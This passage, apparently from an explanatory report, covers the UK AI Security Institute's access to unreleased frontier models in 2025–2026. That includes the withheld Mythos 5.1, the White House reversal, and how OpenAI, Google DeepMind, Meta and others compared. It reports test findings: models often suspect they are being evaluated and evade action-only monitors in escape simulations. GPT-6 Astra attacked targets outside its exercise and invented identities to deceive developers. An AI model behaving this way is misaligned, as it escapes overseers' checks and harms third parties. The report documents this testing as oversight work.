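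Ed Newton-Rex, who had complained that the institute lacked enforcement powers, argued that governments should make independent testing compulsory. He was right about the weakness, since UK AISI's expertise, relationships and access to previous models gave it no claim to the next one. But a British law probably would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain and Parliament would have had little leverage. Fable 5.1 was on general sale, so a law could have made testing a condition of selling it in Britain. Anthropic might then have faced contradictory demands from London and Washington, and its offices, staff and largest customers give Washington more leverage. Compulsory testing would mainly help when a company is unwilling, and would help much less when a foreign government forbids the company to comply.

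The Next Web also set out a more relaxed view, that one withheld model may be a single decision and not a policy. UK AISI had just tested Astra, and Anthropic had given the institute the Mythos preview in April. The article proposed the next launch as the test. The relaxed view failed that test within a fortnight, because by the time Opus 5.5 was out there was a policy, and it covered OpenAI too. The view looked better again after the events of October and November, since the policy was short-lived. But there is no reason to think that Anthropic would have gone back to sharing models by itself if the White House had not changed course.

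Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected the change to last. He called the Financial Times story "just the start of what is to come" and wrote that any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He reasoned that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a network of foreign safety institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

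For security reasons, American officials would understandably want to use a model like Mythos 5.1 to fix their own systems before anyone else, even a close ally, learns where the weaknesses are. The Bletchley Park statement also supports their case, since it divides responsibility by home country.

The argument is weaker for UK AISI. British testers have usually worked on models that stay on the company's computers, so sharing a model with them need not create another copy for spies to steal. Geoffrey Irving, by then UK AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from taking their models. If so, British testers were a small part of the danger. They had also found problems that Americans also needed to know about, such as the behaviour of Mythos 5 in July. Under the same statement, home governments were expected to share their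 results, but no account of the September request mentions an offer to do so.

The American review was also hard for outsiders to judge. Semafor reported that organisations on the left and the right had asked the administration to publish its framework for AI security, and that it had refused. British officials feared that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. In November, PBS NewsHour's *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that officials at the American institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the institute's independence. (CAISI had by then become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) If the White House oversees the institute, its tests may be competent but are less useful as a check on decisions in which the White House has a stake.

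Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested instead that Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less heavily. Nothing officials have said about the request supports this explanation, but it shows how easily access to models could be used as leverage in unrelated disputes.

### October: the White House changes its mind

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction, and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The White House, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

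The British government confirmed it the next day. Stan (2026), in *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, said in connection with a speech in London that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying behind the scenes, but Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles that brought together ministers and the heads of technology companies.

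It is unclear why the US administration changed its position. Reuters saw a softer American attitude towards international work on AI safety, and the administration was also becoming somewhat stricter at home. Two days before the Telegraph's story, the president's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Growing concern about such incidents may have made the administration value the institute that had recently uncovered several, but this is speculation, and ordinary diplomacy may be enough to explain the change.

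The terms are just as unclear, and neither government appears to have published them. The reports agree that UK AISI may receive models before their release, but not on whether American officials must still go first, how long the British will have, or whether they may test versions without safeguards. These details affect how useful early access is, because an institute can do very little if it gets only the version with safeguards, two days before launch.

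Narayan told Bloomberg that he was "very confident" Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country dependent on technology from elsewhere had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any result could be.

Narayan was unusually frank in admitting that the US government could end the arrangement even if the companies kept their word. In 2023 ministers had presented access as something the companies had agreed to give, and had treated a broken promise by a company as the main risk. The British and US governments also still disagreed about regulation, and another dispute could quite easily put access in doubt again. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, had promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards, while President Trump argued that American developers should largely police themselves,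 according to Butcher.

### Mythos 5.2

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four weeks after Narayan's speech. They are again one model with two sets of safeguards.

This time UK AISI was among the testers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card published two days after the launch, has a section on the institute's testing, which the card covers under alignment. UK AISI's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, confirms that the institute tested a pre-release version of the model. So UK access did resume, as Narayan had announced, at least for the first flagship that followed.

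If UK AISI had to wait for the American reversal before it could receive the model, it had at most about four weeks to test it. That would be much longer than the eight days it spent on Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and enough under the institute's own timetable for automated tests and some follow-up by hand. The actual period may have been much shorter, because if Anthropic was still training the model in mid-October, it would probably not have had a nearly finished version to share.

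The pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute had found much lower rates in earlier Claude models, such as 12% for Mythos Preview in the spring sabotage tests, but the scenarios differed, so a direct comparison is unreliable. When a model considers this possibility so often, good test results are weak evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remained low, but that judgement has to rest largely on other evidence.

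The December report also describes a broader trend in which frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when told to, are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. In simulations where UK AISI told models to escape from weak containment, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

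UK AISI had begun this work on Claude before the launch of Mythos 5 in June. Mythos 5.1, which came between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, was the model that Anthropic itself had suspected of being harder to monitor. The institute could study the trend again in November, but by then Mythos 5.1 had been in use for more than two months, and it was too late for a warning from British testers to inform the decision to release it.

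## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others treated the same institutes

Anthropic's competitors dealt with the same two institutes on the same voluntary terms. According to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta joined the same non-binding agreement at Bletchley Park. If they also skipped tests or left testers too little time, those failings probably result from the voluntary arrangement rather than from anything particular to Anthropic.

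| Developer | Access before release | How regular | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK from June 2024, US from autumn 2024 | Most major models; UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | A joint report, UK AISI's own hacking results, summaries in system cards |
| OpenAI | None reported in April 2024; both institutes from late 2024 | Several confirmed rounds | A joint report on o1, an account of work on safeguards, summaries for GPT-6 Astra |
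| Google DeepMind | UK reportedly from early 2024, but Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release | Uneven | For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only that UK AISI had tested it |
| Meta | None reported in April 2024; unclear since | Unknown | No known results |
| Microsoft, xAI | US agreements from May 2026; no confirmed test | Unknown | The agreements only |

### OpenAI

OpenAI started giving UK AISI access to its models before release slightly later than Anthropic did. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI had given the institute no access to its upcoming models. By 20 June the institute had reportedly received only two models before release, one from Google DeepMind and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that count is right, the institute did not test GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, before its launch in May, just as it had not tested Claude 3 before its launch two months earlier.

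OpenAI signed its memorandum with the US institute in August 2024, at the same time as Anthropic. In November, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the 16 included at least one OpenAI model. The total probably includes models already on sale, like the five the institute had tested that spring. The UK and US institutes then tested o1 before its release and published a joint report, as they had for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

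In 2025 OpenAI's work with the institutes on safeguards closely resembled Anthropic's. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account, reports that UK AISI began attacking the biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May. OpenAI had not yet released either product. The testers met OpenAI's staff about once a week and received special configurations and other resources that the public did not have. The summary also describes an attack that combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them. Anthropic had not said how long its own repairs took.

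OpenAI also released products with little or no safety documentation that year. TIME reported that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025, 22 days before the safety report. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier one. Anthropic gave the same reason for releasing Claude Haiku 4.5 without a government test, but it published a system card that disclosed the missing test. Both companies therefore exempted lesser models, and Anthropic was more open about doing so.

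### The same week in September 2026

The most useful comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1 is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days later, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and the first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under OpenAI's safety rules. UK AISI tested the model before release, and the card has two sections on the results.

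For one of these tests, UK AISI drew on recent cases in which models, including Mythos 5 in July, had attacked real open-source projects. Testers gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The internet was simulated, so the model could not reach anyone real. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It wrote malicious code for outside projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. UK AISI was unsure how far these results would apply to real use, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. Still, because the institute works with several developers, it could check one company's model before launch for a problem found in another's.

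The other section covers how hard Astra would be to monitor. UK AISI estimated that Astra could solve competition maths problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty half the time without writing out any reasoning. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was under four minutes. When told to control its written reasoning, Astra obeyed 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could not run such tests on Mythos 5.1 before its release.

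The testers had reasonable depth of access, since they could read Astra's raw reasoning, which ordinary users cannot, but they were short of time. UK AISI could not complete its tests of how easily Astra could be monitored when working as an agent, and it attributed the limited depth of its monitoring analysis to the short testing period. It was still running follow-up experiments on the simulated attacks when the card came out. OpenAI does not say how long UK AISI had, but it discloses that Apollo Research had three days.

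Anthropic had launched Fable 5 in June while UK AISI was still improving its jailbreak. Both companies released flagship models before the British testers had finished, probably because the developer sets the release date and the institute tests as much as it can before then.

The decision not to give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI shared a flagship model with the British that same week. The White House request covered both companies, so the comparison counts against Anthropic unless American officials treated them differently.

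### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro

As of April 2024, London-based Google DeepMind was reportedly the only leading developer to have given UK AISI a model before release. Fortune (2025) wrote that the institute had received earlier generations of Gemini for evaluation.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published no safety report with the model. Two weeks later it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether either government institute had tested the model. Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and the card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added that it had used "third-party external testers", but did not name them.

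The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) published an open letter on 29 August in which sixty British parliamentarians from several parties told Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, that Google had failed to honour the Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. They also wanted it to name the government agencies that had tested the model for each release and give the exact dates.

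In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the letter, PauseAI argued that Google had broken the spirit of its commitment to assess risks before deployment, and had explicitly broken its commitment to explain how, if at all, governments were involved. The second charge is stronger, because Google said it had tested the model internally before release but had not told the public whether a government had tested it, even when reporters asked.

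Google replied that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", as part of its development process, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. But it also told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release, so the institute could not have warned Google of a problem before launch. This was more serious than anything in the letter, which had complained mainly about missing information.

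Google's defence was that the March version was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, had said in April that such releases let Google collect feedback from a limited group and improve a model before its full launch, when it would publish a model card. Within days of the March release, however, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Doshi's explanation would have been a fair reason to delay an outside test if only a few people had the model. According to PauseAI, the "preview" version that followed in April was essentially the same model.

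Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro before giving it to UK AISI, 17 months before Anthropic did much the same with Mythos 5.1. Both companies had given the institute previous models. Google's earlier launch weakens the Financial Times's claim that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer had kept from the institute before launch. The claim holds only if it means an outright refusal, since Google supplied its model later and nobody has reported that it turned down a request. Google also disclosed the order of events five months after the launch, whereas Anthropic has not publicly explained what happened with Mythos 5.1.

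Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind was close by, and that other companies also appeared to have broken their commitments. The letter is therefore not evidence that Google was the worst offender in 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute lists a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind on its website, though joint research does not necessarily include access to unreleased models. Google DeepMind reached an agreement with the US institute in May 2026, about 20 months after Anthropic and OpenAI did.

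### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta questioned whether it should have to deal with the British institute. In April 2024 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction. He said Meta's main relationship was naturally with the US institute.

This matches the home-government reading of the Bletchley Park statement, but Meta does not seem to have acted on it. The US institute did not name Meta when it announced its first agreements in 2024, or when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Meta may have an unannounced agreement, or may have shared models without one.

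A missing test would matter more for Meta than for most of its competitors, because Meta has published the weights of its Llama models and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can still withdraw it or add filters. Nolan reported that the safety information for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

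Like the 2024 agreements, those of May 2026 cover joint research and testing before and after release. According to NIST, they also support testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government may take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break this total down by company, so its announcement establishes that Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing, but not that CAISI had already tested models from either company.

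Even an agreement was a marked change for xAI, which in August 2025 had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, released the month before. The motives of xAI and the other two companies are uncertain. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering a system for clearing new models in advance. The negotiations must have begun before those reports, but the companies may have expected stricter rules and preferred to volunteer. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) had already described voluntary testing as part of an effort to avoid strict British and American rules.

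### Why a ranking is mostly out of reach

No scorecard seems to rate developers specifically on their dealings with government testers. The closest is from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit whose panel of reviewers grades each company's overall safety practices. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the July 2026 edition, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous.

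These overall grades are a poor guide to government access because they can easily hide a company's record on a single matter. Meta moved up without any announced testing agreement, and xAI received a failing grade two months after signing one.

UK AISI could make a much better comparison, because it has tested models from several developers with its own methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Writing about the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK government said that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way and that protection "still varies across companies". But the institute relies on developers' goodwill, so it has good reason not to say publicly which of them did worst.

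The institutes can more easily be blunt about companies that are not cooperating partners. CAISI has published assessments of named Chinese models, including a DeepSeek model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so American testers did not need its permission.

Even a full list of tests would not settle what counts as access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that outside evaluators often get limited model access, limited information and little time. They also write that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

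The evidence supports only a rough comparison of three companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar records since late 2024, except in September 2026, when OpenAI did better. Google DeepMind gave access earlier than either, but it handled Gemini 2.5 Pro at least as poorly as Anthropic handled Mythos 5.1. There are also no reports of a White House request that might excuse Google DeepMind's handling. Too little is known about Meta, Microsoft and xAI to include them in the comparison.

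Counting known gaps would also be unfair to Anthropic in one respect. Two of its gaps, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are known because Anthropic disclosed them, and a competitor that did not disclose similar releases would appear to have a better record.
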